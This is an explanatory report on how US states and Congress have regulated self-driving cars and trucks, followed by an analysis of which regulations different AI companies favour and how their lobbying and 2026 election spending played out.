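Comparing states requires crash data from all of them. NHTSA has collected such data since 2021 under a "standing general order", which rests on its power to investigate defects. The original order required companies to report serious crashes within a day and all others monthly. Serious crashes included those that killed somebody, sent somebody to the hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian. The order covered crashes in which the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company could not avoid reporting a crash by switching the system off at the last moment.

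NHTSA amended the order for the third time in April 2025, dropping the requirement to report some crashes that cause less than $1,000 of property damage but keeping most other requirements. The order applies in every state, including Arizona and California, so a state can no longer keep serious crashes out of public view by not requiring companies to report them. But companies may black out their descriptions of what happened, and NHTSA publishes the reports with little of the context, such as miles driven, that readers need to judge how often crashes happen.

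Kusano and colleagues (2025) combined the federal reports with Waymo's mileage in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles. They found that Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag than human-driven vehicles in similar conditions. Waymo employed the researchers and supplied the data, and estimates of how often human drivers crash are open to dispute. *Regulating Robotaxis* mentions both weaknesses but accepts that the cars are probably safer in routine driving.

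Chen and Shladover (2024), who were independent of Waymo, compared its cars in San Francisco with ride-hailing drivers. They found that Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles, only 9 percent fewer than the 15.5 for Uber's drivers. The true difference is probably larger, because the law required Waymo to report its crashes, while human drivers often do not report minor ones.

Neither study settles whether the cars prevent deaths. Americans have about 1.33 fatal crashes per 100 million miles driven, and Waymo had covered about 200 million miles by February 2026. At the national rate, that distance would produce two or three fatal crashes on average, with a 7 percent chance of none. The national figure also includes rural roads and freeways, where Waymo has driven little.

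These studies compare Waymo with human drivers, so they do not measure the effect of state rules. In 2019 the NTSB found that no comprehensive study had used safety measures to test whether state rules worked, and it warned that even California's and Pennsylvania's might not be the best approach. Comparing Waymo's crash rates in Phoenix and San Francisco would not show whether the rules worked, because the streets differ and the software is much the same. The Texas law allows a better test. Researchers could compare companies' crash rates there before and after May 2026 with the same companies' rates in a state whose rules did not change. But they would have few companies and few serious crashes to study, and frequent software updates could easily hide any effect of the law.

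### Which companies survived?

Uber agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks. Lyft announced in April 2021 that it would sell its unit to a Toyota subsidiary, and GM closed Cruise in December 2024. Waymo now dominates the American robotaxi business. In late 2025 it provided 22 percent of ride-hailing trips within San Francisco.

Early rules explain little about which companies lasted. Waymo grew under Arizona's light rules and California's heavier ones. Uber avoided California's permits and Cruise obtained them all, but both had a disastrous crash and eventually gave up. Money is a better explanation. The leading developers have each spent billions of dollars, and Waymo and Zoox belong to Alphabet and Amazon, which can afford to wait. According to *Regulating Robotaxis*, neither Uber nor Lyft had enough cash to continue after going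 public.

Arizona's leniency may have indirectly hurt Uber, the company it was meant to attract. If the state had questioned Uber's plans, the company might have kept its second operator and avoided the Tempe crash, which damaged its program's reputation. In San Francisco, the DMV's suspension of Cruise benefited Waymo by removing the only other company allowed to charge for driverless rides. Incumbents often gain when a regulator is strict, but the DMV had good reasons to act that were unrelated to helping Waymo.

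Texas's new rules have not closed the market to entrants. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed first-responder plans from 16 companies in February 2026, several of them truck developers. The state's paperwork is a small obstacle compared with the billions of dollars it takes to develop a self-driving car.

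## Why has Congress not replaced state self-driving laws?

A robotaxi company that operates in Phoenix, Houston and San Francisco must follow three states' rules, and a driverless truck may cross several states in a day. Self-driving companies have been asking Congress for one national law since 2016. The House passed a bill in 2017, but the full Senate never voted on it, and no later attempt has gotten that far.

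### Competitors with a common request

In April 2016 Google, Uber, Lyft, Ford and Volvo Cars formed the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets. Uber and Lyft were competing for the same passengers, and Google and Ford were each developing a self-driving car. The coalition's spokesman, former NHTSA head David Strickland, called for a single set of federal standards. In 2022 the group renamed itself the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association. By then its members included developers of driverless trucks and delivery vehicles, such as Aurora and Nuro.

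The coalition fits the prediction that differing state laws unite rivals behind preemption, but few states had passed self-driving laws by April 2016. Four months earlier, California had proposed requiring a licensed driver in every autonomous car. Companies may worry more about one strict state with many customers and engineers than about a dozen lenient states with different paperwork.

GM stayed outside the coalition and fought its members over state bills, but both wanted Congress to preempt state rules and raise the cap on exempt vehicles. In January 2018, GM asked NHTSA to exempt a car with no steering wheel or pedals. An exemption would have covered only 2,500 cars a year, too few for a national taxi service.

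### The House bill of 2017

In July 2017 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the first SELF DRIVE Act 54 to 0. The Eno Center for Transportation's *House Energy & Commerce Unanimously Passes AV Bill* (2017) described such a margin as impossible for almost anything else in Congress at the time. Two days before the vote, a Republican and a Democrat had introduced a placeholder bill while the parties were still negotiating the real one. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, preferred no preemption of state law but said Democrats had managed to narrow it, according to Next TV's *House Energy & Commerce Committee Turns Key on Autonomous Vehicles*. The full House passed the bill by voice vote in September.

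The bill would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of an automated vehicle unless their rule was identical to a federal standard. Unlike existing law, it would have preempted state rules even where NHTSA had issued no standard, including rules on how well software drives. Companies would have had to send the agency a certification describing how they had addressed safety, but the agency could not have made them wait while it reviewed it. Until NHTSA wrote standards, there would have been almost no federal minimum for safety in the areas where states could not set their own. States would have kept control of licensing, registration, insurance and traffic law, unless they used it to restrict a vehicle's design or performance unreasonably.

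The bill also raised the cap on exempt vehicles to 25,000 per manufacturer in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in each of the next two. A company could have put 275,000 exempt vehicles on the road in four years, compared with 10,000 under existing law. The bill left out heavy trucks, as the Teamsters union had wanted.

### How the Senate bill died

The Senate's version was the AV START Act, sponsored by Republican John Thune of South Dakota and Democrat Gary Peters of Michigan. Its preemption clause was similar but covered only the subjects that companies had to address in a safety report to NHTSA. Its caps were lower, at 15,000 vehicles in the first year, 40,000 in the second and 80,000 in the third. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote in October 2017.

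The Senate can pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. Otherwise, supporters usually need 60 of the 100 votes and several days of floor time, which party leaders rarely give to a bill about cars. Dianne Feinstein of California and several other Democrats objected to the self-driving bill. In March 2018, five of them wrote that it would override state safety rules indefinitely, even if federal standards never replaced them. Days later, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

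Opponents outside Congress wanted different changes. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, wanted to stop companies from forcing injured passengers into private arbitration. A robotaxi passenger who accepts an app's terms of service may give up the right to sue in court, unlike a pedestrian hit by the same car, who hasn't agreed to any terms. Trial lawyers earn money from lawsuits, so they had a financial interest in this demand. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls them the biggest obstacle to the widespread adoption of safer cars and says that they profit from injuries and deaths. But lawsuits also compensate victims and can reveal facts that a company would prefer to hide, whereas arbitration is usually private. The lawyers also had reason to distrust a promise that the bill would not change liability, because existing law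 contained a similar promise and the Supreme Court still blocked the airbag suit in *Geier*.

City transportation officials worried that a company might use the word "performance" in the clause to challenge ordinary street rules, since a car's speed and where it stops to pick up passengers are arguably part of its performance. Safety groups wanted a lower cap on exempt vehicles and a "vision test" to show that a car could recognize what was around it. The test looked very reasonable after the Tempe crash, in which the software had failed to classify Herzberg consistently.

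In December 2018 the sponsors tried to attach a revised bill to year-end spending legislation. They failed, and the bill expired with that Congress in January. In 2021 Thune and Peters proposed an amendment to raise the caps. The Teamsters and the trial lawyers opposed it, and it also failed. Smart Cities Dive reports that House members introduced further versions in 2020 and 2021 without success.

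### What the 2026 bill would do

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican who had backed the 2017 bill, introduced a new one in February 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would bar manufacturers from selling an automated driving system without a safety case. This document would have to explain where the system can operate, what hazards the company analyzed, and how the car responds to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses. It would also have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury".

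The manufacturer would choose the criteria for passing its own tests. If it decided that one wrong-way turn in every 500,000 miles was acceptable, its safety case could show that the car met this target. The target would stand unless NHTSA set a stricter one or took action against the car. NHTSA would see the safety case only if it asked. The agency would have until September 30, 2027, to issue a standard requiring safety cases, but if it missed the deadline, it would only have to send Congress a report explaining why.

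Testifying about the January draft, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that companies could start commercial service without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities" (Brooks 2026). His criticism also applies to the February text. Writing a safety case can still make a company think through its hazards, and a company that lied in one would create evidence against itself. But a regulator that reads the safety case before the cars arrive can ask safety questions that Arizona never asked Uber.

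The bill's preemption clause is narrower than the 2017 version. States could not prohibit a manufacturer that has developed a safety case from selling its system or introducing it into interstate commerce. They also could not require their own crash reports. They would keep their powers over traffic law, registration, inspections, insurance and congestion, and injured people could still sue at common law. The bill does not mention arbitration.

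It is unclear whether California could keep its permits, and courts would probably have to decide. The permits govern the use of cars on public roads, whereas the clause covers making cars, selling them and introducing them into commerce. A robotaxi company might argue that putting its own cars into service counts as introducing them into commerce, while California could reply that it was regulating traffic. Sidley reads the clause as stopping states from restricting these vehicles once a safety case exists, but Smart Cities Dive reports that the firm thought states might still regulate vehicles already in use.

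| Bill | Evidence of safety | State rules it would override | Cap on exempt vehicles per manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act (2017) | Certification sent to NHTSA, with no wait for review | Any on design, construction or performance | Rises to 100,000 a year |
| AV START Act (2017) | Report sent to NHTSA | Those on design, construction or performance in areas the report covers | Rises to 80,000 a year |
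| SELF DRIVE Act (2026) | Safety case, shown to NHTSA on request | Bans on sale, and crash reporting | Stays at 2,500, but driverless cars need no exemption to omit manual controls |

The last entry in the table would have mattered most to companies such as Zoox. Under the 2026 bill, federal standards could not require a steering wheel or pedals in a car driven only by software, as long as a passenger could tell it to stop safely and then get out. Another provision would help technology companies. Existing law lets manufacturers test vehicles that do not meet federal standards only if they were already making and distributing compliant vehicles when Congress created this exception in 2015. GM's Michigan bill used a similar definition. The 2026 bill would extend the exception to companies that make only the driving system, and NHTSA could let them carry paying passengers during tests.

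The bill would also benefit car dealers by preserving state laws on the sale, distribution and repair of automated vehicles, including those that stop companies like Tesla from selling directly to customers. Read literally, this exception might even preserve some of the sales bans that the bill is meant to override.

### What changed in a month

The February version of the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* added a list of protected state powers and an exception for dealer laws. These additions benefited states and dealers, but the public would have received less information than under the January draft.

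The January version of the bill gave companies 20 days to report a crash, or 7 days after learning about it if that was later. The February version extended these limits to 30 and 10 days. NHTSA's order, which the bill would replace for automated vehicles, had originally allowed one day for the most serious crashes. In the February version, a police report alone no longer made a crash reportable, and companies no longer had to disclose whether the car had been operating outside the conditions it was designed for. The bill still required companies to report mileage every quarter, which would help researchers calculate crash rates, but this requirement would end after five years.

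The January draft had also suggested, but not required, that a safety case describe how a company manages safety, monitors its cars in use and learns from near misses. The February bill dropped this suggestion, which covered the kind of management failure that the NTSB had found at Uber.

Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, had written the draft with Latta, but she withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the bill in subcommittee, where it passed 12–11. Her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026) called for strong oversight and warned that delay was letting China and other competitors pull further ahead in autonomous vehicles, but did not explain her withdrawal. Members who opposed the bill mostly objected to its preemption clause and weak data requirements. After a blackout in San Francisco left Waymo cars blocking traffic, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts wanted more data on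 cars that stop unexpectedly. The bill's crash reports would not have to include a car that blocks a fire engine without hitting anything.

An industry group representing Waymo and carmakers had promoted the bill against resistance from unions, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). On May 21, the full committee instead approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, a broader bill on car safety, by 48 votes to 1, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026). That bill contained no major self-driving provisions. The one vote against it came from a dispute over preemption, because the bill might have weakened a voter-approved Massachusetts law on car repairs, according to Legis1.

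### Trucks went further than cars

The 2017 bills left out trucks because they were too controversial, but in 2026 legislation on self-driving trucks advanced further than legislation on cars. On May 22, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62–2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transportation bill with a section on autonomous trucks and buses.

The bill would require manufacturers to show that their vehicles drive at least as safely as vehicles with human drivers. This is a clearer test than the "unreasonable risk" standard in Latta's bill, although a company would still have to choose which human drivers to compare with. Autonomous vehicles carrying mainly children, or hazardous materials that require warning placards, would need a person on board. Remote drivers would have to hold the right licenses, work in the United States and count their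 monitoring time toward the legal limit on driving hours. Unions would join industry, police, insurers and safety groups on a committee that recommends further rules. The bill would also fund training for drivers and mechanics.

It would also preempt state rules, by confirming that existing federal preemption on truck safety covers autonomous trucks. The lopsided vote suggests that members will accept preemption if it comes with substantial federal requirements and some protection for workers. But most of them were voting for roads, bridges and transit, so the vote does not show how the truck section would have done alone. Driverless trucks remain contentious outside Congress. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and lawsuits as the trucks move from testing to regular use.

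Some coverage made these rules seem closer to becoming law than they were. The law firm Holland & Knight titled its June summary *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, but in the text Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) report only the committee's vote. In July the committee's chairman, Sam Graves, said the full House could not take up the bill until September at the earliest, according to Ogozalek (2026) in *Graves*. Congress then extended existing transportation programs to December 11, according to Obando (2026) in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*. By November 6 the full House had neither debated nor voted on the bill. Fewer than 20 working days remained, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought the House was unlikely to do so in that time.

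At the start of December 2026, the truck rules and Latta's bill were still only proposals. Both will expire with this Congress in January unless they pass first. Democrats will then control the House, and Rick Larsen is expected to lead the transportation committee. Davis, who works for the campaign group Transportation for America, reports that Larsen wants to start the next negotiation from the BUILD Act, although as many as a third of the committee's seats may go to new members. Davis wants Larsen to start over, arguing that the bill does too little to reform transportation spending.

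### Drivers and unions block local bills

Companies also had trouble where they needed new local laws. In November 2026, unions and ride-hail drivers stalled self-driving bills in Washington, D.C., and Illinois. The D.C. bill would have permitted driverless commercial service, so delaying it was enough to keep the service out.

A ride-hail driver can lose fares to a robotaxi no matter how safely it drives, so crash evidence does not address the drivers' main objection. The drivers are as plainly self-interested as the companies. They are also numerous and scattered, and Olson's theory predicts that such groups organize badly, though unions help them overcome this problem. But if robotaxis cause fewer injuries than human drivers, keeping robotaxis out also harms passengers and pedestrians, who are harder to organize. Giving drivers money or training would protect them with less harm to everyone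 else.

A broad federal law might have overridden local refusals like those in Washington and Illinois, which gives unions another reason to oppose one in Congress.

### Why agreement was not enough

The companies agreed on what they wanted from Congress, but their opponents wanted different things in return. Leaving trucks out of the bill in 2017 helped with the Teamsters but did not address the demands of the trial lawyers, the cities or the senators who wanted federal standards first. Each group could try to block the bill until it got the change it wanted, and the Senate's rules made blocking easy.

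Growth has not helped the industry pass a federal law either. In Callander's theory, an industry becomes harder to regulate as it gains money, workers and customers. Self-driving companies had no commercial driverless service in 2017, when their bill passed its House subcommittee unanimously. In 2026, with robotaxis in several cities, a narrower bill passed the same stage by one vote. By then, growth had made the harms easier to see and given workers a reason to organize, and Congress had also become more partisan. The theory may better explain why Congress has not imposed strict federal rules than why it has not passed the law the industry wants.

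Some of the strongest companies could also manage without a statute. Waymo expanded with conventional cars that had steering wheels, so it did not need an exemption. The lack of a federal law favored such cars over more unusual designs, though nobody had shown that they were safer. NHTSA never granted GM's 2018 exemption request, and in 2024 GM shelved the Origin, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, citing regulatory uncertainty. Zoox waited until July 2026 for permission to put its vehicle into commercial service.

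The public is probably better off because the 2017 bills failed. They would have weakened state regulation immediately in exchange for federal standards that might have taken many years, given NHTSA's record. If they had passed, California might have faced a legal challenge when it suspended Cruise in 2023. NHTSA began collecting crash reports in 2021 without a new statute. But federal law still doesn't require a company to show that its software drives safely before selling rides, and a bill with a strong safety test could have added that requirement.

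National rules could also come from federal regulators. The Trump administration is developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). If NHTSA issued them as motor vehicle safety standards, existing law would preempt differing state rules on the same aspects of performance. The companies could then get much of the preemption they have sought since 2016 without another vote in Congress, but they would have to accept a federal standard first. Local officials do not always oppose national rules. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that San Francisco's leaders supported a federal bill in July 2026 to stop autonomous vehicles from obstructing emergency crews.

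## Which AI companies want which rules?

Self-driving companies fought over state bills, but most hoped to sell the same thing, a trip without a human driver. AI companies make money in more varied ways, so a rule that costs one of them a lot may cost another nothing. Google sells advertising as well as AI, Nvidia sells chips to developers that compete with each other, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in start-ups that build on other companies' models.

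### What each group has to protect

| Group | What it has to protect | Rules that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology firms with other businesses (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta) | Advertising, software and cloud computing | Duties for the customers who put a model to use, enforced by existing regulators |
| Frontier developers that began as entrants (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI) | A place among the few companies with the best models | Safety rules that resemble their own procedures |
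| Publishers of open-weight models (Meta, Mistral) | Freedom to release models that anyone can download and change | No liability for what other people do with a model |
| Start-ups and their investors (Andreessen Horowitz) | Low costs and a choice of models to build on | Rules on harmful uses, with small firms exempt |
| Chip makers (Nvidia) | Sales to as many developers as possible | Few limits on exports |

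Google's letters to the government fit this pattern. In June 2023 it told the Commerce Department that it preferred existing regulators, coordinated by a federal standards agency, to a single new AI agency. In March 2025 it told the White House that developers often have little control over what customers do with a model. That is a fair point when the customer is, for example, a hospital, which knows its patients better than Google does. But a hospital cannot easily test whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, so some duties have to fall on the developer.

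Microsoft is harder to place. In May 2023 it proposed licenses for the most capable models and for the data centers that run them. It owned many such data centers and was OpenAI's largest investor. By November 2024 its leaders had joined Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, in a signed statement calling for governments to regulate only where the benefits outweigh the costs. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic while competing with it, so they can profit from its success even if they disagree with its policy positions.

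Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer, and a safety rule hurts it only by reducing demand for them. It has campaigned against export controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that they will push Chinese companies to build their own chips. Anthropic has asked for tighter controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors and cost it little because it sells no chips. Both companies appeal to the national interest in defending positions that also suit their businesses.

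Elon Musk's support for a pause in AI training could also reflect either self-interest or sincere concern. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking developers to pause training of their largest models for six months, and in the same month he incorporated xAI (now owned by his company SpaceX). A pause would have given xAI time to catch up with OpenAI. But Musk had been warning about AI for years before he founded xAI.

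### OpenAI changes its mind

In May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license of a company that broke safety standards. IBM's witness at the same hearing wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

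Licensing is a classic way to keep out entrants. In June, Andreessen borrowed Yandle's terms and cast the executives who asked for regulation as the bootleggers. But OpenAI had also written in May that companies and open-source projects should be free to build less capable models without licenses or audits. The license would mainly have covered OpenAI and a few rivals such as Google, which could easily have afforded to comply. A start-up would have needed a license only once it reached the frontier. By then it would have found the money to train a frontier model, which probably costs far more than a license.

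OpenAI had been less welcoming to regulation in its private lobbying. In 2022 it urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. By May 2025 its public position had moved in the same direction, and Altman warned another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would badly damage America's lead in AI.

The change of president explains some of this, and so does competition. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best, and an American license would have done little to restrain DeepSeek. Someone who sincerely wanted licensing for safety might have given up on it for that reason, and so might a bootlegger, because a license is a poor barrier if it does not bind the most threatening competitor. The reversal suggests that OpenAI's position depends on its competition, but we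 can't tell from it whether the original proposal was sincere.

### Anthropic, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz

Anthropic has supported more safety legislation than its main competitors, and in October 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser and venture capitalist, accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic has plenty to gain from such laws, because it sells its models to businesses partly on their safety and already publishes the kind of safety plan the laws require. Its competitors might have to hire people and delay releases to do the same.

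Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had backed an exemption for firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups were among its most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but it is less convincing as a defense against the charge that it wants to burden its large competitors. Burdening them may still serve the public if they have been skimping on safety. Support for a rule that burdened Anthropic more than its rivals would be better evidence of its sincerity than support for laws that codify its existing practice.

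Meta opposes rules that hold developers responsible for later misuse of their models. Such rules particularly threaten open-weight models, because a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, cannot recall the model or stop others from removing its safeguards. Meta argues that open models let outsiders find flaws and keep a few companies from controlling AI. Start-ups and academic researchers do benefit from free models, but so does Meta, which earns its money from advertising and loses little by giving away something its competitors sell. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, because more capable systems would raise new safety concerns. He thereby conceded part of the case for regulation, and if Meta keeps its best models closed, it can no longer cite openness as a reason to oppose rules for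 them.

Andreessen Horowitz says it speaks for "Little Tech", the start-ups that cannot afford a large company's lawyers. Fixed compliance costs do fall hardest on small firms. But Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, and a super PAC network that its founders help fund spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote a New York law aimed at large developers. Concern for start-ups does not obviously explain that spending. The firm could reply that the thresholds in such laws tend to catch more companies over time, as Ball also warns, and that start-ups pay for their suppliers' compliance through higher prices. Both effects are plausible, but neither is a reason to oppose every rule for the largest developers.

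### Beliefs or market position?

OpenAI's president funds a political network that wants light regulation, while Anthropic funds one that wants stronger safeguards. Market position alone doesn't explain this difference, because the two companies sell similar models to similar customers. Campaign Legal Center, a group that campaigns for stricter election-money laws, reports in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that both are worth close to $1 trillion and are preparing to list on the stock market.

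Stated beliefs about AI risk also don't fully determine which rules a company wants. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies have since taken quite different positions on regulation.

A company's business is a good guide to the details it fights over, such as who is liable for misuse, whether open models get an exemption and where chips may be sent. Its leaders' views probably matter more to whether it supports any binding rule on frontier models. Even this is uncertain, because a reputation for caution also helps Anthropic stand out from its competitors. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, told NPR that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", according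 to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

### What happens in private

Much lobbying is private, which makes it harder to study than public statements. To learn about it, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and other groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They don't count it as regulatory capture when a company persuades a government to adopt a good rule.

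| Channel of influence | Interviews that called it important (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that rules would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories that depend on company computers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding what a model was trained on |
| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to a famous executive |
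| Media capture | 7 | Shaping what journalists report |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund like-minded candidates |

Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One said that AI companies had not yet made enough money from their products to want barriers around them. Another thought such barriers irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Ball similarly argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades, and expects pressure from professions that AI threatens, such as law, medicine and teaching. But a former congressional staffer said that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, to avoid new costs while forcing competitors up to the same level, which is what Anthropic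 is suspected of wanting.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. The study records what a small group of experts believed in early 2024 and cannot measure how much any channel of influence changed a law. Some of its findings are also out of date. Companies now have large revenues to protect, and donations, singled out in only four interviews, have become one of the industry's most visible tools.

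The study also helps explain how a company can support regulation in public and oppose it elsewhere. Trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI, according to one congressional staffer, and their largest members may have the most control over them. Companies can also gain influence by hiring government staff. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

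Companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying, but not how much of it concerns AI. In 2024 Meta spent about $24 million on all subjects, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. The number of people lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, and industry hired 85 percent of them.

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news reports for signs of capture and identified 249 instances. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and efforts to get around antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor laws. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. News reports overrepresent conflicts that journalists notice, and some of the legal disputes depend on interpretations that a court might accept. The count shows how widely critics see capture, but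 it provides little evidence of how often companies got the rule they wanted.

### The crypto model

In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry showed AI companies a more direct way to influence Congress. Its main super PAC network, Fairshake, supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked unfriendly ones. The industry spent $130 million that year, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Fairshake took credit for the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Congress later passed a major bill on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, according to a news story republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

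Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told a reporter in a story carried by ArcaMax that the technology industry had long asked politicians only to "leave us alone". He said crypto companies had realized that there was "no substitute for building up political power". Duong (2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz and its executives have funded both the crypto super PAC Fairshake and the largest AI political network.

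That AI network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Other large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through another called American Mission. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. Leading the Future says it supports sensible rules on children's safety and privacy, but the nonprofit opposes state regulation, Common Dreams reports.

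The network announced more money than its super PACs reported. It announced $125 million for 2025, but its lead super PAC reported raising $50.1 million that year, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). By April 2026 the network claimed more than $140 million, while Citation Needed, White's publication, later counted $80.8 million in its super PACs' filings. The larger figures may include pledges or money for the nonprofit. Either way, a reputation for having $140 million can frighten a legislator as much as the money itself. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

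Public First was founded a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It has the same structure, with one super PAC for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others wrote AI policy (WYSU, 2026). The gift was almost 28 times what Anthropic had spent on federal lobbying in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections, and that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. The restriction may matter less than it appears to, because if the gift pays for other work, it can free other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June.

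Meta set up its own political committees and focused on the states. One committee spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries, including legislative races, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Meta owns data centers in Texas, where officials have argued over whether to regulate them. An unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists another active committee, in Illinois, and two more holding $65 million that had spent nothing by June. Meta and Google have also jointly backed a super PAC for California legislative races.

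### What the money bought in 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a count Stan reports. Campaign Legal Center found that AI companies and a few individuals had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits by September. Much of that money was therefore spent on other purposes or not spent at all.

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Bores was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) puts the support for Bores from all safety groups at $19 million. He lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote with little help from AI companies and then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

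AI groups then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future made the largest such expenditure, spending $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

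| Network | Main donors | Money | Most expensive contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake (crypto) | Crypto companies and Andreessen Horowitz | $154.5 million spent | Ohio Senate, lost |
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | $80.8 million raised, according to filings | New York's 12th District, where its target lost |
| Public First | Anthropic and others | More than $80 million raised by June, by its own account | New York's 12th District, where its candidate lost |
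| Meta's committees | Meta | $1.9 million spent by June | State races |

The crypto industry did badly too. It spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. Fairshake still advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) separates the races by how close they were and finds that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent about half of its money backing candidates who lost.

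A group can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. Even when its candidate wins a close race, the group's spending may not be the reason. Democrats did very well in November 2026, and PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) shows how much that affected success rates. WinSenate, a Democratic group, spent $281.5 million on decided races, all of it on the winning side. SLF PAC, a Republican group, spent $345.1 million, with only 3 percent on the winning side. Differences in how persuasive their advertisements were are very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

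The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races. But donors like to support likely winners, so some of that money may have gone to candidates who were already likely to win. To isolate the effect of money, a researcher would need to compare similar races in which a group spent heavily in some and nothing in others, for reasons unrelated to the candidates' chances.

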